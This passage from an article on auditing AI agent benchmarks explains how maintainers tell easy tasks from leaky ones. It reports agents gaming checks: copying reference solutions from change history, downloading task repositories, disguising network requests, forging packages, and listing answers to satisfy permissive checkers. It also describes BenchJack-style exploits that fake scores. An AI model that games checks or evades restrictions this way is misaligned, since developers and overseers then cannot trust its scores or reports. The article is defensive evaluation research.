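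The incomplete repairs matter most for finding faulty tasks. Sahoo and colleagues say that these runs passed because the tests didn't cover the missing part, which would make the checkers permissive. The runs averaged about 12 steps, so they would be hard to find by length. The evidence that the repairs were incomplete is indirect. AgentLens assigned the label automatically, and the runs matched on average only 16.7% of the reference steps. An unusual but complete repair could also have a low match, so stricter tests would be needed to find out how many of the 41 were really wrong.

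Even the very short runs may reflect the model more than the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19, including six on one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. No other model had a lucky pass on that task. Flagging short runs would have marked this task six times, but the model's habit of stopping right after an edit explains the passes at least as well as a fault in the task does.

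A long run may likewise reflect a model's habits. On a task from Django, a web framework, GPT-4.1 needed to change one line. The tests passed at step 43, but the agent continued for another 57 steps, rereading the same folders, and used 2.6 million tokens in total. If this were the only pass on record, its length would make a one-line repair look like a demanding task. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* does find that cost carries some information about difficulty, with an AUC of 0.750 for separating hard tasks from tractable ones by the cost of passing them.

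## Telling an easy task from a leaky one

Any list of tasks that weak models passed, or that agents passed in very few steps, will include some sound tasks. Bercovich counts outliers in pass rate and cost among the signs that justify a closer look but don't disqualify a task.

Closer inspection often shows that a task does not leak its solution, even when the suspicion is specific. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents make large changes to real software. A language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and engineers then checked its suspicions. They rejected 26 claims that an instruction gave away the solution, and repaired or discarded only 22 tasks for that fault. The model's suspicions came from reading the task package, not from surprising passes.

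### Innocent explanations

The task may be easy, or have become easy. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, writes that many tasks he reviewed for Terminal-Bench 2 seemed reasonable then but would be too easy now. If a new small model passes such a task, the task may be flagged only because small models have improved. A task that would take a person days can also count as easy. Under the rules of Terminal-Bench 3, a task is too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days, so writing a simple compiler is excluded.

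A surprising pass may mean that the agent is strong at that kind of task. Bercovich points out that language models can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. But GPT-5 sometimes got stuck because it had opened a simple text editor and couldn't operate it. If a task's author estimates difficulty from the time a person would need, a log-analysis task will produce surprising passes even if it has no fault.

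The reference solution may be longer than the task requires, and for good reason. Bercovich wants the reference for a diagnostic task to run the commands that reveal the problem before it fixes anything, because a reference that jumps to the answer may rely on knowledge the agent can't get. An agent that recognises the problem from the first error message will then look suspiciously quick compared with the reference.

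Or the agent may have guessed well. In the shop example, it might see a bracketed number in the error message and correctly guess that brackets mean a refund, while another run might treat the brackets as a typing error and delete them. Single results vary a lot. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, and differences between models and harnesses explained about 3%. The remaining 65% was specific to particular runs, but each model and harness pair attempted each task only once, so this share includes both luck and stable differences in which tasks suit which agent. Repeating the run a few times is an easy way to tell the two apart.

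### When the model remembers the solution

Easy and leaky tasks are harder to tell apart in benchmarks built from open-source projects, because a model may reproduce the published fix from memory. The container and the checker are sound and the fixed code works, but the agent may not have diagnosed the problem.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) looked for such memories by giving models only the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and a few fragments of the bug report, with no access to the code. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing because weaker kinds of recall include naming the affected file, which a model that knows a project well might do without having seen the repair.

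Another method compares the agent's code with the published code. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, measures the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also occur in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never did. All the models worked from the same specifications, so the specifications alone can't explain the overlap. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' passing solutions to its refactoring and test-writing tasks did not look like copies of the reference. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but an agent could still remember the idea of a repair and write different code for it.

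Whether a pass from memory is earned depends on what the score is meant to show. Someone who only wants working code has no reason to object, since programmers rely on memory all the time. But developers usually cite these scores as evidence that an agent can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, and remembering one published patch doesn't help with that. According to *SWE Atlas*, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified over contamination concerns, and Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorisation from the headline scores of Claude Opus 4.7.

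Maintainers can't remove a solution that a model has memorised the way they can delete a stray file. Dan and colleagues cut off the agents' network access to everything except the model, but acknowledge that this prevents only retrieval during the test, not memorisation during training. Models also differ in which solutions they have memorised, so a task may be a fair test of one model and not of another.

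### The Terminal-Bench 3 production record

The record of how contributors and reviewers built Terminal-Bench 3 shows how well pass rates and costs can separate easy tasks from faulty ones. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, from September 2026, analyses 1,081 proposed changes to the benchmark, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, which cost about $106,000. The runs were of four kinds:

| Kind of run | Number | Question it answers |
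| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 21,219 | Does an agent pass when asked to do the task? |
| Adversarial agent | 4,668 | Does an agent pass when asked to do so by any available route? |
| Reference solution | 1,605 | Does the checker accept the author's solution? |
| Empty solution | 1,309 | Does the checker reject a run that does nothing? |

The study calls a pass "honest" if it comes from an ordinary run. The label depends only on the instruction the agent received, so a pass would still count as honest if the agent came across a leaked answer and used it.

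Reviewers turned down many proposed tasks, and the honest pass rate differed according to the main reason:

| Main reason for rejection | Mean honest pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Too easy | 0.64 |
| Poor quality or metadata | 0.45 |
| Exploitable checker | 0.41 |
| Broken or nondeterministic | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 0.17 |
| Checker tied too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 0.10 |

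Tasks with exploitable checkers had a lower average pass rate than tasks that were too easy, probably in part because ordinary agents often do not find or use an exploit. A reviewer who started with the highest pass rates would therefore tend to reach the easy tasks before the exploitable ones. A pass rate of 0.5 would be unremarkable for either kind of task, so it can't identify the fault.

These labels are rough. A language model read each review discussion once and assigned one main reason, so a task that was both easy and exploitable appears under only one label. Reviewers presumably also looked at the pass rates before calling a task too easy, which would make the 0.64 partly a result of how they judged easiness.

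#### What a cheap pass costs

The study also compared tasks by the fewest output tokens used in an honest pass. This comparison covered 346 tasks that at least one ordinary agent had passed, excluding those with a suspect checker or a broken reference solution. The median was 12,388 tokens for the 129 tractable tasks, which agents passed often, and 24,829 for the 217 harder tasks.

The AUC of 0.750 mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 0.700 to 0.801) comes from this comparison. It means that when a harder task is paired with a tractable one, the tractable task's cheapest pass costs more than the harder task's in about a quarter of pairs.

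The lower median is the more useful one for short-run flags. Half of the tractable tasks had a pass that used fewer than 12,388 tokens, even though nobody had found anything wrong with them. Short passes are therefore normal on sound easy tasks, and a cutoff based on token counts from hard tasks would flag many of them. The study excluded suspect tasks, so the comparison covers only one side of the likelihood ratio and doesn't show how many tokens passes on leaky tasks use.

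Part of the gap may also come from taking the minimum. The tractable tasks have higher pass rates, so they tend to have more passes, and the lowest token count among many passes is usually lower than the lowest among a few. Suppose that passes on every task used between 10,000 and 40,000 tokens, spread evenly. The lowest count would average 20,000 tokens among 2 passes and about 11,400 among 20, although the tasks did not differ in the tokens needed to pass. The data are also observational, and different tasks had different mixes of models, harnesses and budgets, so the token counts partly reflect those differences.

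### Follow-up tests in order of cost

If pass rates and token counts can't show whether a task is easy or leaky, someone has to examine the task itself. Four tests are useful, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort.

#### Read the run for the necessary work

A reviewer can check the record for work that no honest agent could have skipped. Sometimes that work takes a minimum amount of time. Bercovich wrote a task in which the agent installs Windows XP in a virtual machine, and the installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes under emulation. Even a highly skilled agent could not honestly pass this task in five minutes.

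The record may also show where the agent found its answer. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the repository the task came from. A reviewer who only skims the commands can miss such a request. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's own address. If the log is hard to follow, Bercovich suggests turning the agent's commands into a script and stepping through it.

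#### Check the result by an independent route

The next test is to verify the result without the original checker. In the shop example, a reviewer could add up the orders in a spreadsheet and compare the totals with the agent's report. If they differ, the checker has accepted a wrong answer.

For code, the reviewer can apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the container that the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks in that container by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Similarly, when real agents running on Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, couldn't download a package, they forged it or the records that identify it. Their solutions passed in the original containers but failed in fresh ones.

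A more laborious version is to have a person do the task from the instruction alone. Dan and colleagues did this after every edit to an instruction, using an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the edit only if the engineer's solution passed. For a flagged task, this would also give a realistic estimate of the work an honest solution takes. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

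#### Remove or alter the suspected leak and rerun

If the first two tests suggest a leaked answer, the reviewer can remove it and run the same agent again. In an earlier round of the SWE-Bench Pro revision, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them again. About a third of the passes therefore seem to have depended on copying, although some of the failures may have been bad luck on the second attempt. The model could apparently have solved the other two thirds without copying, so copying doesn't prove that an agent lacked the ability.

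The reruns need a comparison because results change between runs anyway. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes when leaks were blocked. Readers need the second number to judge how much of the change was noise.

If the leak is in the instruction, the task's author has to rewrite it. The instruction for one SWE-Bench Pro task identified the block of error-handling code to change. The repaired instruction only describes which error the program should report. If the leak is a file, altering it can be more informative than deleting it, as in the earlier test with a wrong hint. Bercovich recommends running the normal solution again after any repair, because a repair can make the task impossible.

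#### Submit a deliberately damaged solution

Last, a reviewer tests the checker by breaking a correct solution in a known way and submitting it. A sound checker should reject it.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to several benchmarks. Veritas is a system that writes checkers automatically, and the researchers needed to know which official checkers they could trust as a standard. One of the benchmarks was DeepSWE, which has hand-written checkers for long programming tasks. The researchers removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks.

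They also tried removing single lines. A patch with one line missing got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was a comment or documentation, so they didn't use this result. Some of the larger blocks could have the same problem. If a block only tidies the code, a correct solution doesn't need it, and a checker should accept a patch without it. The count of 36 permissive checkers may therefore be somewhat too high.

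On Terminal-Bench 4.0, researchers ran the reference solution and damaged its output, for example by increasing the first number by 10%, deleting a record or cutting off the last tenth of a file. They also shortened the reference script. Six of the 66 tasks accepted a result that was actually wrong. But only 33 tasks could be tested, because the reference solution didn't work or gave no verdict in the researchers' environment on most of the others. The rate among testable tasks was therefore 18%.

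When a checker accepts a damaged solution, a person needs to review the solution before counting the acceptance as a checker fault, because the solution may still be correct. The Terminal-Bench checkers accepted 44 of 133 damaged solutions, but 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task. In some of these, the damage had removed only a progress message or a check that did not affect the result.

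Testing a task's checker with slightly wrong solutions can find faults that a do-nothing run misses. Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A do-nothing run failed on 122 of them, but the checkers for 33 of those 122 accepted at least one solution with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. Those 33 checkers caught only about half of such errors.

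The choice of damage matters because a generic change may miss the one requirement that a checker doesn't test. Reading the checker's code helps the reviewer find that requirement. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, one checker for a data-processing job compared five overall counts but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to. A solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, starts from the specification instead of the checker's code. Language models alter the reference solution so that it violates one stated requirement but still passes the tests of existing behaviour. Each altered solution must come with a concrete situation in which it behaves differently from the original, and experts help review it.

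If the checker accepts a wrong solution, the maintainers can strengthen the checker or drop the task. *SWE-ABS* (2026) has an agent revise the tests until the reference solution passes and the damaged version fails, while keeping the tests general enough to accept other correct solutions. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired one by adding a single check. In one of the discarded tasks, a data store that never saved or returned anything would have passed.

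### What the tests show together

No single one of these tests identifies every fault, but their results taken together usually do. The table shows the results to expect when only one of these explanations applies to a task.

| Explanation | Work in the run | Result, checked independently | Rerun without the suspected leak | Damaged solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound easy task | All the necessary work, though perhaps very little | Correct | Still passes | Fails |
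| Trivial specification | Little or none | Correct | Still passes | Passes if the damage only undoes the reference's work |
| Leaked answer | Copying or looking up in place of the work | Correct | Fails, or passes after doing the work | Fails |
| Permissive checker | Incomplete or mistaken work | Wrong or incomplete | Still passes | Passes |
| Recalled solution | Little diagnosis before a complete answer | Correct | Still passes, but may fail if the task changes | Fails |
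| Lucky guess | An unsupported choice | Correct | Often fails, even with nothing removed | Fails |

A task whose solution the agent remembers gives almost the same results as a sound easy task. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to change the task so that the remembered answer no longer works. In the shop example, the reviewer could change the file format so that refunds end in "CR" instead of having brackets around them. An agent that understands the script should adapt, while one that remembers a published repair may submit the old line.

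### One flagged task from start to finish

In this invented example, a small model passes the shop task in four commands, while most other agents need about twenty, and a reviewer investigates.

The record shows that the agent ran the script, saw a bracketed amount in the error message, changed the line that reads amounts and reran the script. The edit follows from information the agent had already seen. The reviewer adds up the orders in a spreadsheet, and every total matches. Nine of ten further runs by the same model also pass, so the first pass wasn't luck.

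The reviewer then searches the container and finds the author's repaired script in a temporary folder. The flagged run never opened that folder, but the other runs might have. After the reviewer removes the file, the model passes eight of ten new runs, again in about four commands. A difference of one pass in ten could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the model depended on the file.

The next step is to run the checker on three damaged solutions. It rejects one that skips refunds and one that increases a single total by 10%. It accepts a script that ignores the orders and writes the correct totals as fixed values. The checker tests with only one orders file, so it can't distinguish this script from one that works. To avoid this problem, Bercovich advises testing on examples beyond the one the agent received.

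The agent earned the flagged pass and the repair is easy, but the task had two faults that this agent never used. The reviewer removes the leaked script, adds a second orders file to the checker, and confirms that the reference solution still passes and an untouched container still fails. The small model still passes in four commands, so the task will trigger the same flag next time. A note of the finding would save someone from repeating the investigation.

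### Keeping or dropping sound easy tasks

The repaired shop task is now sound, but a maintainer might still want to delete it. Running a task that every frontier agent passes costs money and adds almost nothing to a comparison between them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) measures the information a task gives about an agent's ability as p(1 − p), a formula from item response theory in which p is the chance of a pass. The value is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so the easier task gives about a fifth as much information.

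Ndzomga tested this on results from eight agent benchmarks. Keeping only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% removed 44–70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks that had enough tasks in that range. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the full rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. Choosing the same number of the easiest tasks did nearly as well, at 0.89, while choosing the hardest gave 0.64. The easiest tasks did well partly because many benchmarks had few very easy tasks, so the selection included many of medium difficulty. These results support skipping easy tasks to save money, but they give no reason to think that easy tasks make a ranking less accurate.

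The method preserves the order of agents much better than their scores. Ndzomga advises against using it for claims about absolute capability and recommends occasional runs of the full benchmark. Pass rates depend on which agents took part. If 95% of frontier agents pass a task but only half of small models do, the task is among the most informative for comparing small models.

The repaired SWE-Bench Pro has this pattern. The best system solves 99.4% of its 642 tasks, while cheaper and weaker systems solve 87.2% to 97.5%. Dan and colleagues give other reasons to keep the full set. Developers can compare cost and speed on tasks that every system can solve, and a failure on a task that all recent systems pass is a useful warning that an update has broken something. They report a separate set of 51 hard tasks for comparisons nearer the frontier. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie on the other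 591 tasks, but on the hard set Astra solves 46 and Gemini 30.

Deleting every task that a weak model passes changes what the benchmark measures. Researchers building language datasets tried a similar method, adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that this can remove examples of skills that the task requires but the chosen model has already mastered. On a coding benchmark, it might remove most tasks that involve reading an error message and fixing one line, so the score would no longer show whether an agent can do that common job.

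Filtering is also unfair to models related to the one used as the filter. Suppose two equally good small models each pass 50 of 100 sound tasks, 30 of which both pass. If the maintainers delete the 50 tasks that the first model passed, its score on the recorded runs drops to 0 out of 50, while the second model scores 20 out of 50. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering changed the ranking of models, and that a model's rank never improved when the filter was based on the same pretrained model.

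Such a filter also keeps broken tasks, because no agent passes them. In the Terminal-Bench 3 record, ordinary agents never passed 125 tasks, and *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* found that 47 of these gave no sound evidence of difficulty. Of the 47, the reference solution failed on 14, and technical failures dominated the runs on 8. Agents could pass 4 only by getting around the checker, and for 21 there wasn't enough evidence that a solution existed.

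A benchmark meant for frontier agents can reasonably reject easy tasks, as Terminal-Bench 3 does, if its rules state this purpose. If people already use a benchmark to compare a wide range of systems, it seems better to keep the easy tasks that are sound, report their results separately and run frontier agents on them only occasionally.

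## Faults that only strong agents expose

A task that no null or weak agent passes can still be leaky, because using a leak can take skill. Suppose the author of the shop task deletes the repaired script from the container but leaves it in the project's change history. To use it, an agent has to suspect that the history contains something useful, recover the right version, and fit it to the current files. A small model that never checks the history may fail, which makes the task look properly difficult.

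If a weak agent has a 30% chance of completing each of those three steps and a strong agent has a 90% chance, the weak agent uses the leak in 0.3³ = 2.7% of its attempts and the strong one in 0.9³ = 73% (all figures are invented). Even over ten independent attempts, the weak agent has only a 24% chance of using the leak at least once. The 60% recall assumed for the weak model in the 1,000-task example is therefore realistic only for leaks that are easy to find and use.

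Short-run flags can miss such a leak too, because finding and using it may take as long as an honest repair.

### Scale AI's audit of passing runs

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues had language models read 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks: the original SWE-Bench Pro, MCP Atlas, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Agents' Last Exam and the test-writing part of SWE Atlas. The runs came from 29 groups, each consisting of one model's passes on one benchmark.

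A program first searched each run for warning signs, such as use of the change history, contact with outside hosts, or access to files that the grading depends on. If the agent had read the history, the program also compared what the agent saw with what it submitted. A language model judge then read every run, flagged or not, along with any flags, the submission and the checker's output. The judge labelled each pass legitimate, unearned, or a violation (an unearned pass with evidence of deliberate exploitation), and treated a pass as legitimate unless it found evidence against it.

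A second judge then argued the opposite case. If the first label was "legitimate", the second judge tried to establish a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first label was "unearned" or "violation", it saw the verdict and its reasons, and tested whether the evidence supported them. When the two judges disagreed, another model decided. These disagreements changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

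The researchers checked the judges against 39 runs that two of them had labelled by hand. When they could use all three labels, the two researchers agreed on 31 runs, and the judges gave the same label on all 31. This result is encouraging, but it excludes the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest. Even for clear cases, 31 correct labels out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

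The largest differences between models were on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Many of the violations involved reference solutions that agents could reach through the change history. On the other four benchmarks, no model's rate exceeded 13%.

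In both pairs of models, an audit of the earlier model's passes would have missed most of the leaks. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed 49 tasks in common, and at least one of them committed a violation on 37 of these: Fable 5 alone on 25, Opus 4.7 alone on 1, and both on 11. An audit of Opus 4.7's passes would therefore have found 12 of the 37, even though Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one. In the same comparison between GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, an audit of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes would have found 2 of 72.

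Counting only violations exaggerates the second gap, because GPT-5.1 Codex also had 29 unearned passes without evidence of deliberate exploitation, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, the violations and these other unearned passes would have given a maintainer grounds to inspect 31 tasks after auditing GPT-5.1 Codex and 73 after auditing GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### Configurations and missing tasks

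Luo and colleagues used existing runs, so the groups differed in harness and in whether agents could reach the change history or the network. Some of the rise from 24% to 73% may therefore reflect easier access to the leak rather than greater skill. For the same reason, the researchers don't attribute the later fall to better alignment.

The rates also depend on which tasks each model passed, because only passed tasks count. A model that stops copying the solution may fail the task, which then drops out of that model's total. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%, so the missing tasks explain only about 7 points of the 62-point fall between the two models. Missing tasks explain even less of the fall to zero from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which passed only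 8 fewer tasks but had 71 fewer violations.

This drop shows that testing with only one strong agent can miss leaks. An audit of GPT-6 Astra's passes would have confirmed no violations, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 71 of the same 104 tasks. A capable agent exposes a leak only if it can reach the leak and is inclined to use it.

### Repairs that leave another route open

Luo and colleagues also repaired three leaky tasks and had agents attempt them again. A common test of a repair is to replay the recorded exploit, which should now fail, and run the reference solution, which should still pass. This shows that the recorded exploit no longer works, but an agent may still be able to get the same information another way.

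On one SWE-Bench Pro task, the first repair removed the protected material from the change history, and the replay failed as it should. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts read it. The researchers removed the copy and ran two models again, with up to four attempts each. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the protected material.

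Even this result is limited by the number of attempts. An agent that could still find another copy in one attempt out of seven would miss it in eight straight attempts about 29% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that the tested agents didn't reach the information in the attempts they had.

One task in Agents' Last Exam required agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models had downloaded a published description, each from a different place, so blocking individual addresses would not have worked. The researchers cut off outside network access, which closed the leak. In three new attempts per model, the only pass was one by Fable 5, after extensive geometric work. That pass showed that an agent could still solve the task without the published description.

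In the remaining SWE-Bench Pro case, the task's configuration also contained a field that pointed to the solution. The harness never used that field, so editing it would have had no effect, and the repair had to change the container that the agent received.

### More reasoning and more shortcuts

A single model can miss a fault at one setting and expose it at another. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and identifies the eastbound trains. The model has to find a rule that explains why those trains are eastbound, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule labels every listed train correctly, so an answer that just names the eastbound trains one by one also passes.

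The researchers detect such answers by grading each one again on a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, in which all the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works after "train0" becomes "t1", but a list that includes "train0" doesn't. An answer that passes the original and fails the renamed version is a shortcut. The method doesn't require the model's reasoning or a second run.

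On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). Testing the checker only at low effort would have revealed nothing wrong. The extra effort also produced more real solutions, raising the share of the hardest 250 puzzles with a valid rule from 8% to 44%.

Weak agents can expose faults too. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the family, took 368 shortcuts, compared with 4 for the full GPT-5. On the hardest puzzles, nano found a valid rule only 3% of the time but satisfied the original checker about 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-5. A designer who expected nano to do badly would have noticed the fault at once from its pass rate.

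GPT-4o also did poorly on the hardest puzzles but took no shortcuts, so weakness alone doesn't explain them. Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models that, as far as is known, had been trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. To test this link, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The copy rewarded by the permissive checker learned to exploit it midway through training, while the copy rewarded by the equivalent-version check did not. These results come from one family of logic puzzles without tools, so they can't show how common the pattern is in agent tasks.

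The equivalent-version check can be adapted to some agent tasks where the submission can run on new input. In the shop example, a checker could rename the regions, shuffle the rows of orders.csv and run the submitted report.py again. Each region's total would stay the same under its new name, so the task's author would already know the correct answers. A script that stores the original answers would fail. A copy of the author's script would pass both times, so the check finds permissive checkers but not this kind of leaked answer.

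### Agents told to look for shortcuts

An audit of ordinary runs finds only the shortcuts that agents happened to take. Another way is to ask agents to look for shortcuts. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The agents couldn't see the checkers' code.

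They found shortcuts on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 47 of 89 tasks had them. A judge model confirmed the shortcuts, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. The 16% estimate mentioned earlier comes from *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a forerunner of this study published in June.

A pass by an agent instructed to cheat still needs checking, because the agent may have solved the task legitimately. The judge classified 25% of the 4,848 passing runs as legitimate solutions.

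#### BenchJack

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, which attacks a whole benchmark instead of one task at a time. BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in this study, to map how the benchmark runs and grades tasks, search the code for eight classes of flaw, and then write a program that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official entry point, leave the repository unmodified before the evaluation starts, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a run.

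BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. It reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The high scores came mainly from flaws that affected every task. Typical causes were a checker that ran in the agent's own environment or trusted files that the agent could alter.

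The finished exploits can be very simple. The one for SWE-bench relies on a nine-line file. An agent had to understand the grading code to find it, but a fixed script can then use it on task after task. An exploit like this shows that the score can be faked, but not that any model has faked it. For benchmarks that are expensive to run, the procedure allowed the agent to test its exploit on a small sample of tasks, so some of the near-perfect rates may be extrapolated from those samples.

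The researchers had a second coding agent patch the flaws and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but new ones appeared, and only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On the four benchmarks with the sounder designs, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A different attacker might still find exploits on those two where BenchJack found none.

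### Hardening by weaker models

Benchmark maintainers can't test their tasks with models that don't exist yet. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues therefore asked whether repairs guided by a weaker attacker would hold against stronger ones. The repairs held in part, and much better against attackers that couldn't read the checker's code.

The procedure first moves the checker into a separate container that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. A small model, usually GPT-5.6 Luna, can see the checker's code and tries to pass the task without doing it. If it succeeds, a fixer revises the task. Before accepting the repair, the system reviews the change, replays known legitimate solutions, and has a fresh agent solve the task without hints. The small model then tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

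Three stronger models attacked the results. The table shows the share of tasks where Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts, before and after hardening. SETA is a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attacks without the checker's code | Attacks with the checker's code | Honest attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 102 | 87% → 18% | 100% → 72% | 96% → 98% |
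| SETA | 155 | 99% → 50% | 100% → 86% | 97% → 95% |
| KernelBench | 53 | 98% → 0% | 100% → 89% | 100% → 100% |

Before hardening, Opus 5 could exploit 295 of these 310 tasks without seeing the checker. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those 295 (68%). When it could see the checker's code, it could still exploit most tasks in all three collections. On Terminal-Bench, hardening reduced the success rate of these attacks from 99% of attempts to 63%, but an agent that can keep trying needs to succeed only once to exploit a task.

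Much of the benefit came from showing the checker's code to the small attacker. When the researchers withheld the code from it during hardening, Opus 5, which could see the code, later succeeded in 91% of its attacks on Terminal-Bench instead of 63%. Information can therefore make up for some of a weak model's lack of skill. A team that can afford only a small model would do better to give it the checker's code and ask it to find a shortcut than to run it on the tasks normally.

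Without the safeguards for honest solutions, some repairs to the Terminal-Bench tasks blocked legitimate work as well as exploits, so Opus 5's honest attempts on the hardened tasks succeeded only 71% of the time, compared with 91% when the safeguards were used.

### What a clean result shows

Passing the null-agent test rules out very few flaws. An agent that changes nothing should fail every SWE-bench Verified task, but BenchJack's script passed almost all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues' checklist for benchmark builders recommends null runs, but links them to only one of its eight flaw classes, gaps in the evaluation logic. That class contributed to the main exploit on one of the ten benchmarks.

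A clean result should reassure a maintainer more when the checks have higher sensitivity, or recall. Suppose 22% of tasks are exploitable, as in the terminal-task audit, and the null and weak agents together catch a tenth of those without false alarms. A task they don't flag then still has a 20% chance of being exploitable. If they caught half, the chance would be 12%. Nobody has measured this sensitivity for agent tasks in general, and it will differ between a forgotten answer file and a weakness deep in the grading code.

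The more sensitive methods cost more and have gaps of their own:

| Method | Cost | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Null agents | Almost nothing | Goals already met, and checkers that accept empty or fixed output | Anything that requires a search or a working program |
| Ordinary runs by weak agents | A few cheap runs per task | Exposed answers and shortcuts that take little skill | Leaks that are hard to find or use |
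| Directed attacks | From a small model's time to repeated frontier runs, plus a check of each pass | Shortcuts an attacker can construct, including ones no ordinary agent has used | Shortcuts beyond the attacker's skill or budget |
| Audits of strong agents' passes | Strong agents' runs, plus at least two judgments per pass | Shortcuts that affected real scores | Leaks on tasks the agents failed or solved honestly |

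Directed attacks can be inexpensive. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues estimate that hardening, including repairs, costs $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench. These estimates exclude some of the judging and preparation, as well as the frontier models' later attacks.

It is still worth running the cheap checks first. They need no judge, because an agent that does nothing clearly hasn't done the work when it passes. They also make later attacks more useful. If an empty file passes a task, an attacker has no reason to look for a subtler fault, and the maintainer pays for an elaborate search that finds only the simplest one. Because repairs can introduce new faults, it makes sense to repeat the null runs after each repair.

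Maintainers should probably run a directed attack on the harness and the shared grading code next, because one flaw there can affect every task. They can then attack individual tasks, starting with a small model that can read the checker. Audits of strong agents' passes come last because they need completed runs, though normal use of the benchmark produces those anyway. Maintainers have to repeat these audits as new models arrive, even if the previous model's passes looked clean.
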